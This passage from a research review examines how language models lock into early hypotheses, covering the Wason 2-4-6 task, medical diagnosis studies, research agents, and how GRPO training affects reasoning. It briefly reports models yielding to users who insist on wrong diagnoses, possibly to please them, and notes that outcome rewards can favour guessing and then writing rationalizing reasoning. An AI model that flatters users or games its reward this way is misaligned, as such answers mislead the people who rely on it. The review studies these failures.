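The researchers found the same pattern in GPT-4o and o1-preview, although they tested o1-preview on only 150 questions per condition. In a 2026 journal version, Kumaran and colleagues report that both biases extend from simple factual questions to reasoning tasks.

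The experiment also shows that studies can miss the effect of a model's own earlier writing if they start a fresh prompt at each stage, as Srirag and colleagues did in their triage study. In a real conversation, the model can see everything it has already written.

In Zuo and colleagues' simulated consultations, patients insisted on a wrong diagnosis, and the models often gave in. The models may have mistaken insistence for evidence, or they may have learned in training to please users. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, the opposing advice came from another model with no stake in the answer, so their result suggests that models overrate disagreement even without a person to please. But the user's message also told the model being tested that it could change its answer, which it may have taken as a hint. Researchers could separate these explanations by presenting the same objection once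 as the user's opinion and once as the output of a system with known accuracy, without inviting the model to change its answer.

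## Do models look for evidence against their own hypothesis?

Language models mostly test a hypothesis on cases that fit it, and reasoning models find the right answer more often when a prompt tells them to look for exceptions. Researchers supplied the contrary evidence in the experiments on revision, but a model working alone has to find it. If the model runs only tests that its hypothesis is bound to pass, it will have no reason to revise that hypothesis.

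### The 2-4-6 task

The psychologist Peter Wason demonstrated the problem in 1960 with an experiment that *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes and adapts for language models. Wason's 29 participants learned that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and had to discover it by proposing other sets of three. After each proposal, an experimenter told them only whether the new numbers fitted. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

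Suppose a participant guesses that each number is two more than the last:

| Numbers tested | Answer if the guess is right | Actual answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 10, 12 | Yes | Yes | The guess survives |
| 6, 4, 2 | No | No | The guess survives |
| 1, 2, 3 | No | Yes | The guess is wrong |

Numbers that go up by two always get a yes because they also fit the true rule, so only numbers that increase in some other way can expose the mistake.

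The answer to 8, 10, 12 therefore favours neither rule. A participant who grows more confident in the narrow rule relative to the broad one after ten such answers is locked in. But even a participant who weighs the evidence correctly, and so keeps the same odds, won't discover the mistake. Experiments that measure only how people respond to evidence would miss this failure to discover it.

The six participants whose first announced rule was correct had run an average of 1.79 tests that contradicted their current guess for every test that fitted it. Among those whose first announced rule was wrong, the ratio was 0.24.

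In 1987, Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued that testing cases that fit a guess is not necessarily a bias. If the true rule is narrower than the guess, these are the tests that can refute the guess. Someone who guesses "increasing numbers" when the rule is "goes up by two" will discover the mistake by trying 1, 2, 3. A doctor who orders a scan for a suspected pulmonary embolism is also testing a case that fits her hypothesis, and a clear scan would count heavily against it. The strategy fails when the first guess is too narrow, as it usually is in Wason's task.

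### Language models on the same task

Jhaveri and colleagues tested eight models, three of them with thinking mode both on and off, for eleven versions in all. Each game began with three numbers that fitted the hidden rule and three other rules. For example, 97, 67, 37 fits both "all prime numbers" and "contains a prime". If the hidden rule is "contains a prime", a model that guesses "all prime numbers" and tests only primes will always get a yes. To discover its mistake, it needs to test a set that includes both primes and non-primes, such as 7, 8, 10.

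In each of 80 games, the model took 45 turns. On each turn it stated a guess about the hidden rule, proposed three numbers and learned whether they fitted the rule, but not whether its guess was right. To classify these tests, another language model turned each guess into a short program that checked whether the next three numbers fitted the guess. The researchers then divided the number of tests that contradicted the guess by the number that fitted it, counting only tests before the first correct guess. One researcher checked 200 of the classifications by hand and found that 197 were right.

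All eleven model versions mostly ran tests that fitted their guesses. For every test that fitted, they ran between 0.14 and 0.72 that didn't. They found the hidden rule in 6% to 33% of games without thinking and 21% to 73% with it. GPT-4o found the rule in nine of 80 games, always on its first guess. In the other 71 games, it ran 45 tests without finding the rule.

Thinking did not make the Qwen3 models test their guesses more severely. It raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33% to 41%, but lowered its ratio of tests that contradicted its guess to tests that fitted it from 0.50 to 0.14. The higher ratio without thinking may partly reflect carelessness, because a test that breaks the model's own rule by accident also counts as contradicting.

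Versions with higher ratios generally found more rules, but stronger models may do better on both measures. Success could also depend on whether a model tends to think of the kinds of rules the researchers chose. To control for this, Jhaveri and colleagues gave three Qwen3 models a list of candidate rules and told them each was equally likely. Higher ratios still went with more success.

However, Qwen3-8B found 69% of the rules with the list, compared with 21% in the main experiment. Luck explains some of the rise, since five random guesses among what seem to have been twelve candidates would find the rule 42% of the time. The rest suggests that the model often failed because it never generated the right rule, which is closer to missing knowledge than to lock-in. The ratio can't separate the two because it doesn't measure how firmly a model held a guess or whether it dropped a guess after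 an answer refuted it.

### Prompts that encourage exceptions

Jhaveri and colleagues tried two remedies that psychologists had developed for people. For Think-in-Opposites, they told the model to pick a feature of the example, think of numbers with the opposite feature and test whether they still fit. For Dual-Goal, they asked the model to discover two rules, one for numbers called DAX and one for all other numbers, called MED. A model that looks for examples of MED is therefore also looking for exceptions to its DAX rule.

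The table covers the models with thinking on. Each cell gives the share of rules found, followed by the ratio of contradicting to fitting tests.

| Model | Standard prompt | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 21%, 0.15 | 36%, 0.35 | 40%, 0.55 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34%, 0.19 | 48%, 0.26 | 58%, 0.40 |
| Qwen3-32B | 41%, 0.14 | 61%, 0.54 | 60%, 0.77 |
| R1-distilled Llama, 70B | 35%, 0.32 | 46%, 0.48 | 50%, 0.61 |
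| QwQ-32B | 50%, 0.36 | 59%, 0.37 | 58%, 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73%, 0.66 | 78%, 0.75 | 78%, 0.77 |

On average, success rose from 42% to 55% with Think-in-Opposites and to 57% with Dual-Goal. When the models ran without thinking, the prompts did not reliably change which tests they chose. In those runs, Think-in-Opposites raised success by about 6 percentage points, and Dual-Goal lowered it by about the same amount.

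More contradicting tests did not always lead to more success. When Qwen3-14B had the list of candidate rules, Think-in-Opposites raised the model's ratio from 0.87 to 1.91, but the model found 79% of the rules with or without it. Jhaveri and colleagues suggest that this version of the task was too easy for the choice of tests to matter much.

### Does the habit carry over to other tasks?

Next, the researchers had Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B play games with the Think-in-Opposites prompt, then trained each model to choose the same tests without it. They evaluated the trained models on new number rules and on two other kinds of task.

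In the Blicket test, which psychologists designed for children, the player has to work out which objects turn on a machine and what rule determines this. In the mathematics test, a model was told when its answer was wrong and could try again up to five times. Asterisks mark statistically significant gains.

| Task | Qwen3-8B, before and after training | Qwen3-32B, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
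| New number rules | 21% → 35% | 41% → 64%* |
| Blicket test | 32% → 34% | 57% → 77%* |
| AIME 2025 mathematics | 33% → 60%* | 73% → 80% |
| BeyondAIME mathematics | 30% → 40%* | 52% → 54% |

The habit therefore carried over to the Blicket test only in the larger model and to mathematics only in the smaller one, though the larger model had less room to improve in mathematics. After training, the larger model still scored lower on the Blicket test than the 86% it had reached before training when the prompt told it to think in opposites.

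The mathematics figures count every problem solved by the last attempt, so they would also rise if training improved the first attempt. The model was also told that its answer was wrong. Trying a different approach after that is useful, but it is a different skill from looking for the mistake unprompted.

### Which tests models request in a medical case

In the blood cancer study by Braitsch and colleagues, models had to request test results one at a time and could stop whenever they were ready to diagnose. They made an average of 7.5 requests in the first round, 4.2 in the second and 1.8 in the third. They obtained about 57% of the available results in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, which offered the genetic tests that distinguish subtypes.

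Some models stopped before requesting a result that could have proved them wrong. Kimi K2 Thinking diagnosed septic shock from pneumonia without requesting any tests, although a routine blood count would have revealed signs of leukaemia. GPT-OSS 20B wrote that it needed a genetic test to rule out a more aggressive lymphoma. It then wrongly assumed that the patient did not have that lymphoma and recommended the standard treatment.

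Braitsch and colleagues counted such errors by having Claude Opus 4.6 read the full written reasoning of 17 models. Each of the 1,008 evaluations covered one model's reasoning in one round of one case. Opus 4.6 marked 93 errors, in 89 of the evaluations. The most common types were search satisficing (ending the search after finding one plausible explanation), premature closure and anchoring. Opus 4.6 marked one error for Claude Opus 4.5 and 16 for Qwen3 Next 80B.

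In one of the most serious cases, Qwen3 Next 80B kept a diagnosis of infection through all three rounds and never recognized that the bone marrow disease for which the patient had received a transplant had returned. But a lung infection was a reasonable first diagnosis, and the results did not refute infection, which she did have. The model's mistake was to stop looking for a second disease.

Models also had access to the benchmark's grades for their earlier answers. In another case, Qwen3 Next 80B kept a wrong diagnosis in the second round after writing that its earlier answer had been graded partly correct. Some of the persistence in this study may therefore come from the grades rather than from lock-in.

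The error counts are also limited because they rely on what the models wrote. If a model settles on a diagnosis first and then writes a balanced rationalization, a reader may find no error. Claude rated the reasoning in 91% of the evaluations as high quality, although the 32 models in the full study averaged only 56% on the benchmark.

Some of the labels are also doubtful. The only error marked for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was confirmation bias, in the lymphoma case that GPT-OSS 20B got wrong. Yet in the published excerpt, Sonnet uses the genetic results to reject its first diagnosis and reach the right one.

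### Research agents

An AI research agent chooses its own experiments, so it can miss contrary evidence or find it and disregard it. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) studied both problems in more than 25,000 runs across eight scientific domains. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or gpt-oss-120b. Some tasks mainly required carrying out a known procedure, such as a molecular simulation. In others, such as identifying the ions in a solution, the agent had to form hypotheses and choose experiments to test them.

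Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgment, an update or a commitment, and marked which steps depended on which. The researchers then searched the resulting diagrams for patterns:

| Pattern | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent never updated a belief | 71% |
| The agent gathered evidence but did not use it | 68% |
| The agent stated a hypothesis without designing a test for it | 53% |
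| The agent revised a belief after evidence refuted it | 26% |
| The agent tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

The 26% covers all runs, including those in which nothing was refuted, so it is not the rate at which agents dropped refuted hypotheses. If evidence had refuted a hypothesis in only 40% of runs, for example, agents would have revised their beliefs in about two thirds of those. Unused evidence was most common in the procedural tasks (82%), where many results may need no response. The 63% rate of untested hypotheses in the tasks that depend on hypotheses is more worrying, although it too relies on an AI's reading of the written steps.

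People who read agents' work found similar problems. *Into the Unknown* (2026) examined 64 attempts by nine agents to solve open scientific problems. One recurring fault was that agents accepted results as satisfactory despite contradictory evidence. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and in research tasks the models relied on their first attempts. Relying on a first attempt could be a sign of lock-in, but a model may also stop there because it judges the work good enough and has seen no evidence against it.

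*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that trained scientists routinely ask what the evidence would look like if they were wrong, while models do not reliably do so unless prompted. Results from the number games support this distinction, since the same reasoning models chose more revealing tests when prompted to.

Researchers disagree about whether better instructions and software around a model can fix the problem. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that these changes alone cannot, because performance differed little between two common agent frameworks. But both frameworks were general-purpose, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether a framework designed to make agents look for refutations would help.

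Two other projects built such frameworks. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent that only planned its work never stated a belief and then updated it against the evidence. It did both when a protocol required it to link every change of belief to a specific finding. This shows that agents will follow the procedure, though a recorded belief may still be a rationalization. *EvoSCM* (2026) has agents make predictions that could fail and choose experiments that distinguish between competing explanations. Its agents gave more accurate explanations than baseline agents in all three domains tested. The framework also changes how agents store and revise hypotheses, so the choice of experiments may account for only part of the gain.

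## Does reinforcement learning on reasoning make lock-in worse or better?

Rewarding a model only for right answers can teach it to catch its own mistakes, but it can also lead it to settle on an answer early and write reasoning that hardly affects that answer. In 19 of 40 puzzle tasks tested, a small model's answers came to depend less on its reasoning. The studies so far measure early commitment, flawed reasoning and stopping too soon, each of which can accompany lock-in but doesn't establish it.

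Researchers use three comparisons that are easy to confuse:

| Comparison | What differs | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| One model before and after training | The training | Whether training changed the model's behaviour |
| One model with thinking on or off | Whether the model reasons before it answers | What the reasoning does, in a model that has already had the training |
| More or less thinking | The length of the reasoning | Whether extra reasoning helps, provided the model doesn't choose the length itself |

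Comparing the same model before and after reinforcement learning isolates the effect of training. Training two copies of a model with different rewards isolates the effect of the reward. Comparing two different models isolates neither effect, so o1-preview's lower script concordance score than GPT-4o's is little evidence about training.

### What an outcome reward teaches

GRPO, a widely used training method, has a model attempt each question several times and scores each attempt against the others:

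score = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a model gets two of eight attempts right. In one, it guessed the answer at the start and then argued for it, while in the other it derived the answer. Both earn a reward of 1 and a score of 1.73, so training encourages them equally. The six wrong attempts each score −0.58, even if one of them was careful reasoning with a slip in the last line.

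Over many questions, however, the reward favours whichever method succeeds more often. If guessing works 25% of the time and deriving the answer works 60% of the time, derivations earn the reward more than twice as often. Backtracking that turns a wrong answer into a right one also earns the full reward. But if guessing works as well as deriving, the reward doesn't favour deriving.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, shows that models can learn to reconsider in this way. DeepSeek rewarded it only for accuracy and for using the right format. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) reports that R1-Zero's responses grew longer during training and that it began to reconsider what it had written. R1 also learned from curated examples of reasoning, so its habits may not all come from reinforcement learning.

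However, reasoning models often keep their first answer when they reconsider it. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined what these models write after they first reach an answer. Over 90% of their reflections confirmed that answer, and usually under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Some of this is expected, since a right answer needs no correction.

### Reasoning before and after training

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, made the clearest before-and-after comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 tasks, such as geometry problems and matrix puzzles. To measure how much its answers depended on the reasoning, they cut each chain of thought after every token and compared the probability of the final answer there with its probability after the whole chain:

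causal importance = average of JS(p_k, p_T) over all cuts

Here p_k is the probability after k tokens, p_T is the probability after the whole chain, and JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal. A score near zero means the answer was about as likely at the start as at the end.

Causal importance fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and ended below 0.1 on 18. It rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Yu and colleagues also tested whether another model could work out the answer from the reasoning without seeing the question. This became harder on 17 tasks.

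The model may not have needed to reason on many of these tasks. Yu and colleagues trained other copies to answer directly. Where both measures had ended low, these copies did better than the ones trained to reason, by about 5 points on average. On the remaining tasks, the copies trained to reason did better by 18 points. Committing early on the first group of tasks was therefore not a mistake.

Tasks with low causal importance before training also usually had low causal importance afterward. On eight tasks with scores near zero, showing the model 64 worked examples before reinforcement learning raised causal importance to about 0.4 by the end of training, compared with about 0.05 without them. Accuracy improved as well. Adding a reward for causal importance also increased it, without reducing accuracy.

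### Does early confidence go with flawed reasoning?

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, looked for a connection between early commitment and bad reasoning. Their measure works as follows:

1. Force several answers at each of eleven points, from 0% to 100% of the chain, and record the share that match the model's final answer.
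2. Calculate the Spearman correlation between these shares and their position in the chain. It is 1 if the share rises at every step and near 0 if there is no trend.
3. Call the chain prematurely confident if the correlation is below 0.4.

The Spearman correlation uses only the order of the values, which can mislead. A chain whose confidence rises in equal steps from 0.90 to 1.00 gets a correlation of 1 and counts as gradual, although the answer was nearly fixed at the start. A chain whose confidence fluctuates throughout can count as premature. These cases may be uncommon, because a measure that accounts for the size of the changes put 89% to 96% of chains in the same group as the correlation did.

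Gai and colleagues applied the measure to two models with 32 billion parameters, one of them a reasoning model. They used o3-mini to check each statement in the reasoning against the question and the earlier statements. The table gives the average number of flaws o3-mini found per chain.

| Benchmark | Prematurely confident | Gradually confident |
|---|---|---|
| CSQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.47 | 0.17 |
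| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 2.78 | 2.50 |
| LSAT (law school admission test) | 5.84 | 4.36 |
| MuSR (long puzzles, such as murder mysteries) | 1.14 | 1.05 |

The difference is large on CSQA but only about 10% on GPQA and MuSR, and on MuSR it reverses at some other thresholds. Wrong answers don't fully explain the difference, because even among correct answers on CSQA, 10.0% of the prematurely confident chains contained a flaw, compared with 4.8% of the others.

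The most common flaw was a conclusion that contradicted the reasoning before it. One question asked what committing murder could prevent someone from doing. The model wrote that murder does not prevent a person from going to jail but likely causes it, then chose "go to jail".

Another example from Gai and colleagues is less convincing. The question asked which idea a man named James might dislike. The model wrote that he would probably favour one option and chose a different one, and at least 92% of its forced answers agreed throughout. The researchers call this a contradiction, but it is sensible to rule out an option James would favour when the question asks what he would dislike. If the auditor made many such mistakes, the flaw counts are too high, though this would not necessarily create a difference between the groups.

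### Training a model to become confident later

Gai and colleagues then used the game Countdown to study training itself. The player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, given 467, 55 and 524 and a target of 936, the player can compute 467 + 524 − 55.

During ordinary GRPO training, some versions of Qwen2.5-3B stopped reasoning and wrote only the final equation. When Gai and colleagues told one of these versions to explain its thinking, it solved 59 of 100 problems and the auditor found 169 flaws. A version that had kept reasoning solved 98 and had two flaws. They conclude that outcome rewards amplify premature confidence. But they compared two trained versions, gave one of them an unfamiliar instruction, and report no scores for a single model before and after training. Yu and colleagues' results are better evidence on that point.

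To discourage early commitment, Gai and colleagues added a penalty to GRPO. They forced answers at six evenly spaced points, from the start of the chain to its end, and recorded the share that were right at each point, c₁ to c₆:

penalty = η × (0.5c₁ + 0.3c₂ + 0.1c₃ − 0.1c₄ − 0.3c₅ − 0.5c₆)

The constant η sets the strength of the penalty, which they subtracted from the attempt's GRPO score. A negative penalty is therefore a bonus. These invented trajectories show how it works when η is 1:

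| Chain | Share of right answers at the six points | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Confident throughout | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0 |
| Gradually confident | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | −0.65 |
| Sudden jump halfway | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | −0.90 |
| Wrong throughout | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Right at first, then wrong | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | +0.90 |

A chain that is right from the start gets neither a penalty nor the bonus that a gradual chain gets. The formula gives the largest bonus to a chain whose confidence jumps suddenly and late. Because the formula counts only right answers, a chain locked in to a wrong answer scores zero, the same as a chain that is right throughout.

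The gains were very uneven:

| Task | Model | Accuracy, ordinary GRPO | Accuracy, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, hard | Qwen2.5-3B | 19.1% | 61.1% |
| Countdown, easy | Qwen2.5-3B | 79.2% | 81.4% |
| Science questions | Qwen3-1.7B | 68.5% | 72.6% |
| Science questions | Qwen3-4B | 73.9% | 76.8% |
| Science questions | Qwen3-8B | 71.7% | 77.5% |
| Hard mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 32.2% | 35.1% |

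The hard Countdown result may partly reflect an ordinary training run that went badly. The model from that run solved only 24.0% of problems even with 128 attempts at each, which suggests that its attempts were much alike. The paper's appendix also gives that model's accuracy as about 30%, not 19.1%.

Partial credit probably helped too. When all eight attempts at a problem fail, ordinary GRPO scores them equally, so the model learns nothing. The new formula gives a bonus to failed attempts that came close to the right answer late in their reasoning. To separate the two effects, Gai and colleagues applied the formula only to correct attempts. Accuracy on hard Countdown still rose by 24.0 points, so discouraging early confidence seems to help by itself.

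A model trained on its forced answers could in principle learn to answer badly when interrupted, without reasoning any better. But among correct answers on hard Countdown, the share with a flaw fell from 23.5% to 9.2%, which suggests that the model's reasoning improved at least somewhat.

### Why training has different effects on different tasks

Gai and colleagues attribute the uneven results to two factors, reasoning utility and reasoning accessibility. Reasoning utility is how much more accurate a model becomes when trained towards gradual confidence than towards early confidence. Reasoning accessibility is how readily the model writes chains in which confidence grows gradually early in training, before the reward has had much influence.

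They compared two pairs of Countdown tasks. The model ended up less prematurely confident on the task with higher accessibility when utility was similar, and on the task with higher utility when accessibility was similar. Two pairs are only weak support for this explanation, but it also fits Yu and colleagues' finding that starting habits tend to persist.

Accessibility can also explain why hard problems don't always teach a model to reason. Guessing works badly on them, but if the model almost never derives the answer successfully, training rarely has a successful derivation to reinforce.

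The largest model that Gai and colleagues trained had 8 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the much larger models most people use. Early confidence also has sources other than reinforcement learning. Before any such training, larger Qwen3 models were more prone to it on chemistry questions than smaller ones, perhaps because they already knew more of the answers.

### Agents that answer against their own beliefs

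An agent that gathers its own evidence can stop too soon. In one task from *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an agent lifts cups one at a time to find a red cylinder. After two lifts, the cylinder could still be under cup 2 or cup 4. The agent should lift another cup, but it may guess instead, and half of the time the guess will be right and receive the full outcome reward.

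Sin and colleagues had three small vision-language models list the answers they still considered possible before each action. They instructed the models to answer only when the evidence identified one answer. Depending on the model and benchmark, the models still answered on 3% to 68% of turns where the evidence was insufficient and their own list contained several answers.

The researchers then trained the models on games in which the simulator could calculate exactly which answers the evidence still allowed. Their reward compared each action with this calculation. In the cup example, lifting another cup scored about 0, while guessing cup 4 scored about −7.4 whether or not the cylinder was there. The table shows the share of all games, across three benchmarks, that ended with the model answering before it had enough evidence.

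| Model | Before training | After training with an outcome reward | After training with the evidence-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 69.0% | 72.0% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 86.3% | 88.6% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.5% | 84.7% | 42.0% |

This comparison does isolate the effect of training, and the outcome reward left the problem roughly unchanged. However, the models learned little from it. In up to 53% of the groups of attempts, none succeeded, so the models had nothing to learn from in those groups. Average accuracy fell by 1.0 percentage point with the outcome reward and rose by 17.1 points with the evidence-based one.

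After training with the evidence-based reward, the models answered on only 0.1% to 2.2% of the turns where the evidence was insufficient and their list was still open. But they were no better at interpreting evidence. With the same amount of evidence, their answers were no more accurate than before, and when they narrowed the list to one answer, it was often wrong. The training therefore reduced premature closure, but the experiment did not test whether the models would abandon a favoured answer when new evidence contradicted it.

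### Thinking on or off

Turning on a model's thinking mode has had mixed effects. It nearly eliminated Qwen3-32B's bias against contrary facts in DERELAB, and thinking models were much less likely to rationalize contradictory answers to reversed questions. Results on medical tests were less favourable.

*LLM Reasoning Does Not Protect Against Clinical Cognitive Biases* tested Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B, each with and without reasoning, on BiasMedQA, a benchmark of 1,273 medical cases that tests seven biases. Overall, the reasoning versions had about four times the odds of answering correctly. But reasoning did not consistently protect either model from bias, and it made Llama more vulnerable to several kinds, including recency bias, the tendency to favor recently seen diagnoses.

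A reasoning model can be more vulnerable to a bias and still be more accurate on the biased cases. The odds ratio for recency bias was 0.5. If that figure describes how much the bias reduced the advantage of reasoning, the reasoning version of Llama still had about twice the standard version's odds of being right. The Llama comparison also mixes the effect of reasoning with the effect of further training, because Llama-3.3-70B has no thinking mode and needs that training to become a reasoning model.

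*Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* (Diyasena, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared the Instant and Thinking modes of a newer model. Each mode answered 193 questions from a British exam for doctors three times. Instant got 94.8% right and Thinking 97.2%. Two reviewers then classified the errors without knowing which mode had made them.

| Main error | Instant | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
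| Premature closure | 3 | 0 |
| Anchoring | 0 | 1 |
| Confirmation bias | 3 | 2 |
| All errors | 30 | 16 |

These numbers are too small to show that thinking reduces one bias or increases another. All three cases of premature closure came from a single question that Instant got wrong every time. The reviewers could judge the reasoning only from the model's own explanations. OpenAI does not disclose how the modes differ, so they may differ in more than the amount of reasoning.

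On one question, about how a drug had disturbed a patient's electrolytes, thinking seems to have led the model away from a good first idea. Thinking identified the correct mechanism but dismissed it as "too trivial" and looked for another. It answered incorrectly in two of three attempts, while Instant answered correctly in two of three.

*Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) compared a model's direct answers with its answers after full reasoning and found that reasoning often reproduced a wrong direct answer. Lock-in could explain this, but so could missing knowledge.

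### Abandoning a good idea too soon

Underthinking is the tendency to drop a promising line of reasoning before working it out. It is close to the opposite of lock-in, and it may be a side effect of training that rewards models for trying other approaches. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced the term in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* after studying R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview, two early reasoning models. The models' wrong answers used 225% more tokens on average than their right answers and switched between ideas 418% more often.

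Frequent switching may only show that a problem is hard, so Wang and colleagues also checked whether the abandoned ideas could have worked. For each wrong response, they calculated:

underthinking = 1 − (tokens up to the end of the first correct idea / all tokens)

In one response, the first idea was correct and ended after 411 of 7,681 tokens, which gave a score of 0.946. A response with no correct idea scored zero, because the model had no promising idea to abandon.

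Wang and colleagues report that over 70% of wrong responses contained at least one correct idea. That figure may be much too high. Language models judged the ideas, and in a check they accepted about 18% of the incorrect ones. A response could contain 25 ideas. If the judges' mistakes were independent, a response with only six ideas, all incorrect, would have about a 70% chance of having at least one accepted.

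Better evidence comes from making a model continue with an idea it had dropped. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *SteadyThought* with four models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model a question and one of its abandoned ideas, and suppressed words such as "wait" and "but" so it would continue to an answer. When the answer was right, they trained the model to prefer that continuation to its original switch to another idea. Average accuracy rose by 1.9 to 4.0 percentage points, and the models used 19% to 35% fewer tokens. The gains extended to programming, although all the training problems were mathematical.

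*SmartSwitch* (2025) reports that underthinking becomes more common as problems get harder, while *First Try Matters* found that models reflect more on easy problems. Both can be true because they measure different behaviors. A model can reach an answer to an easy problem quickly and then check it repeatedly, whereas on a hard problem it may keep changing approach without reaching an answer.

Marjanović and colleagues describe a chain with several of these faults, in which R1 works out how many ways eight people can sit at a round table if three must sit together. It first got the correct answer, 720, but gave it up too easily. It then tried fixing one person's seat, got the wrong answer, 240, and returned to that method several times. It also abandoned another idea halfway and later got 480.

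Marjanović and colleagues also found that R1 was most accurate on each problem within a certain range of reasoning lengths, and that longer chains did worse. But the model chose the lengths itself, as in Kraishan's tests of anchoring and other biases, so some chains may have been long because they were already going wrong.

Training a model to persist with an idea could also worsen lock-in, because the model might keep a bad idea as firmly as a good one. Peng and colleagues tried to avoid this by rewarding persistence only where the idea had led to the right answer. Researchers could check whether this worked by giving the models problems where the first idea is wrong and comparing how often they abandon it before and after training.

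## Does asking for several hypotheses before an answer help?

Models often include the right diagnosis on a list even when they don't rank it first, so asking for a list might protect against lock-in. Results so far are mixed. In one large set of experiments, asking models for five estimates instead of one reduced some biases and increased others. A panel of simulated doctors, with one assigned to object, raised a strong model's accuracy by only about three percentage points.

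### Prompts that ask for alternatives

A differential-generation prompt tells a model to write out a differential before it answers. A short version might be:

> List the four diagnoses that best explain this patient's findings. Give the evidence for and against each one. Name a finding or test that would separate the top two. Then rank all four by probability.

Listing several diagnoses is meant to prevent premature closure, and asking for evidence against each one is meant to counter confirmation bias. A finding separates the top two diagnoses if its likelihood ratio is far from 1. The ranking comes last because a model that ranks the diagnoses first may choose evidence to fit the ranking.

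A consider-the-opposite prompt challenges a single hypothesis, the model's leading one. It might tell the model to assume that its leading diagnosis is wrong, then ask which findings that diagnosis doesn't explain and what else could explain them. In the number games, a similar instruction helped reasoning models find more of the hidden rules. The prompt may also lead a model to abandon a correct answer, because models can give criticism too much weight.

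### When the list is only decoration

A model may settle on an answer before it lists any hypotheses, even if the prompt asks for the ranking last. For example, a model that has already settled on pulmonary embolism can add pneumonia and a pulled muscle, give thin reasons for each, and rank embolism first. The list would look balanced but would be a rationalization of the earlier choice.

One way around this is to collect answers from several independent runs. Another is to have one copy of the model propose diagnoses and a fresh copy weigh them in a separate context that doesn't include the first copy's preference. Kumaran and colleagues' results suggest that this could help, because Gemma 3 changed its answer much more often when its earlier answer was hidden.

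Independent runs help only if they differ. Suppose each run has a probability q of listing the right diagnosis. The chance that at least one of k runs lists it is:

1 − (1 − q)^k

If q is 0.2, five runs have a 67% chance of listing the diagnosis at least once. If q is zero, more runs don't help. Litwin and Parente (2026), in *Performance of Claude 3.5 Sonnet Compared to Human Readers*, found that the second situation can be common. They repeatedly gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, 20 multiple-choice cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. It was right every time on nine cases, right 90% of the time on one, and wrong every time on the other ten, which running the same prompt again would not have fixed.

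Asking for a list of hypotheses also makes a model write more, which can improve its answer regardless of what the extra text says. If the list takes 1,000 tokens and a plain answer takes 200, a fair test would compare the list prompt with the majority answer from five attempts at the plain prompt. Otherwise, any improvement may just come from the extra computation.

### Do models write good differentials?

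Two studies from April 2026 seem to disagree about how well models list possible diagnoses. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, gave 21 models 29 teaching cases in stages. Mass General Brigham's press release on the study, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, reports that every model failed on more than 80% of the differentials (lists of possible diagnoses), yet named the right final diagnosis over 90% of the time. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, found that OpenAI's o1-preview included the right diagnosis on its list in 78.3% of 143 difficult published cases.

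Most of the gap comes from what the two groups measured:

| | Rao and colleagues | Brodeur and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 21, with optional reasoning settings off | o1-preview, a reasoning model |
| Information available | The opening of the case | The full case presentation |
| What counts as success | Every correct option and no wrong one | The right diagnosis anywhere on the list |
| Result | Over 80% failed | 78.3% succeeded |

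Rao and colleagues' rule is very strict. Suppose a question offers ten possible diagnoses and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it will get all ten right only about 20% of the time. The study's other figures suggest that something like this happened. In its regression analysis, accuracy on differentials was only about 21 percentage points below accuracy on final diagnoses. If models had scored below 20% on differentials and above 90% on final diagnoses, the gap would have been more than 70 points, so the accuracy figures must give credit for partly correct answers.

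The rule used for o1-preview was lenient in a different way. A longer list is more likely to contain the right diagnosis, and the 78.3% figure includes no penalty for wrong ones.

Differences in scoring probably explain more than differences in information. Brodeur and colleagues also tested the full o1 model on 76 real emergency cases at three stages. Two physicians received the same information as the model, and two others scored all the diagnosis lists without knowing who had written them. The table shows how often the lists contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

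| | At triage | After the emergency doctor's assessment | On admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 67.1% | 72.4% | 81.6% |
| Physician 1 | 55.3% | 61.8% | 78.9% |
| Physician 2 | 50.0% | 52.6% | 69.7% |

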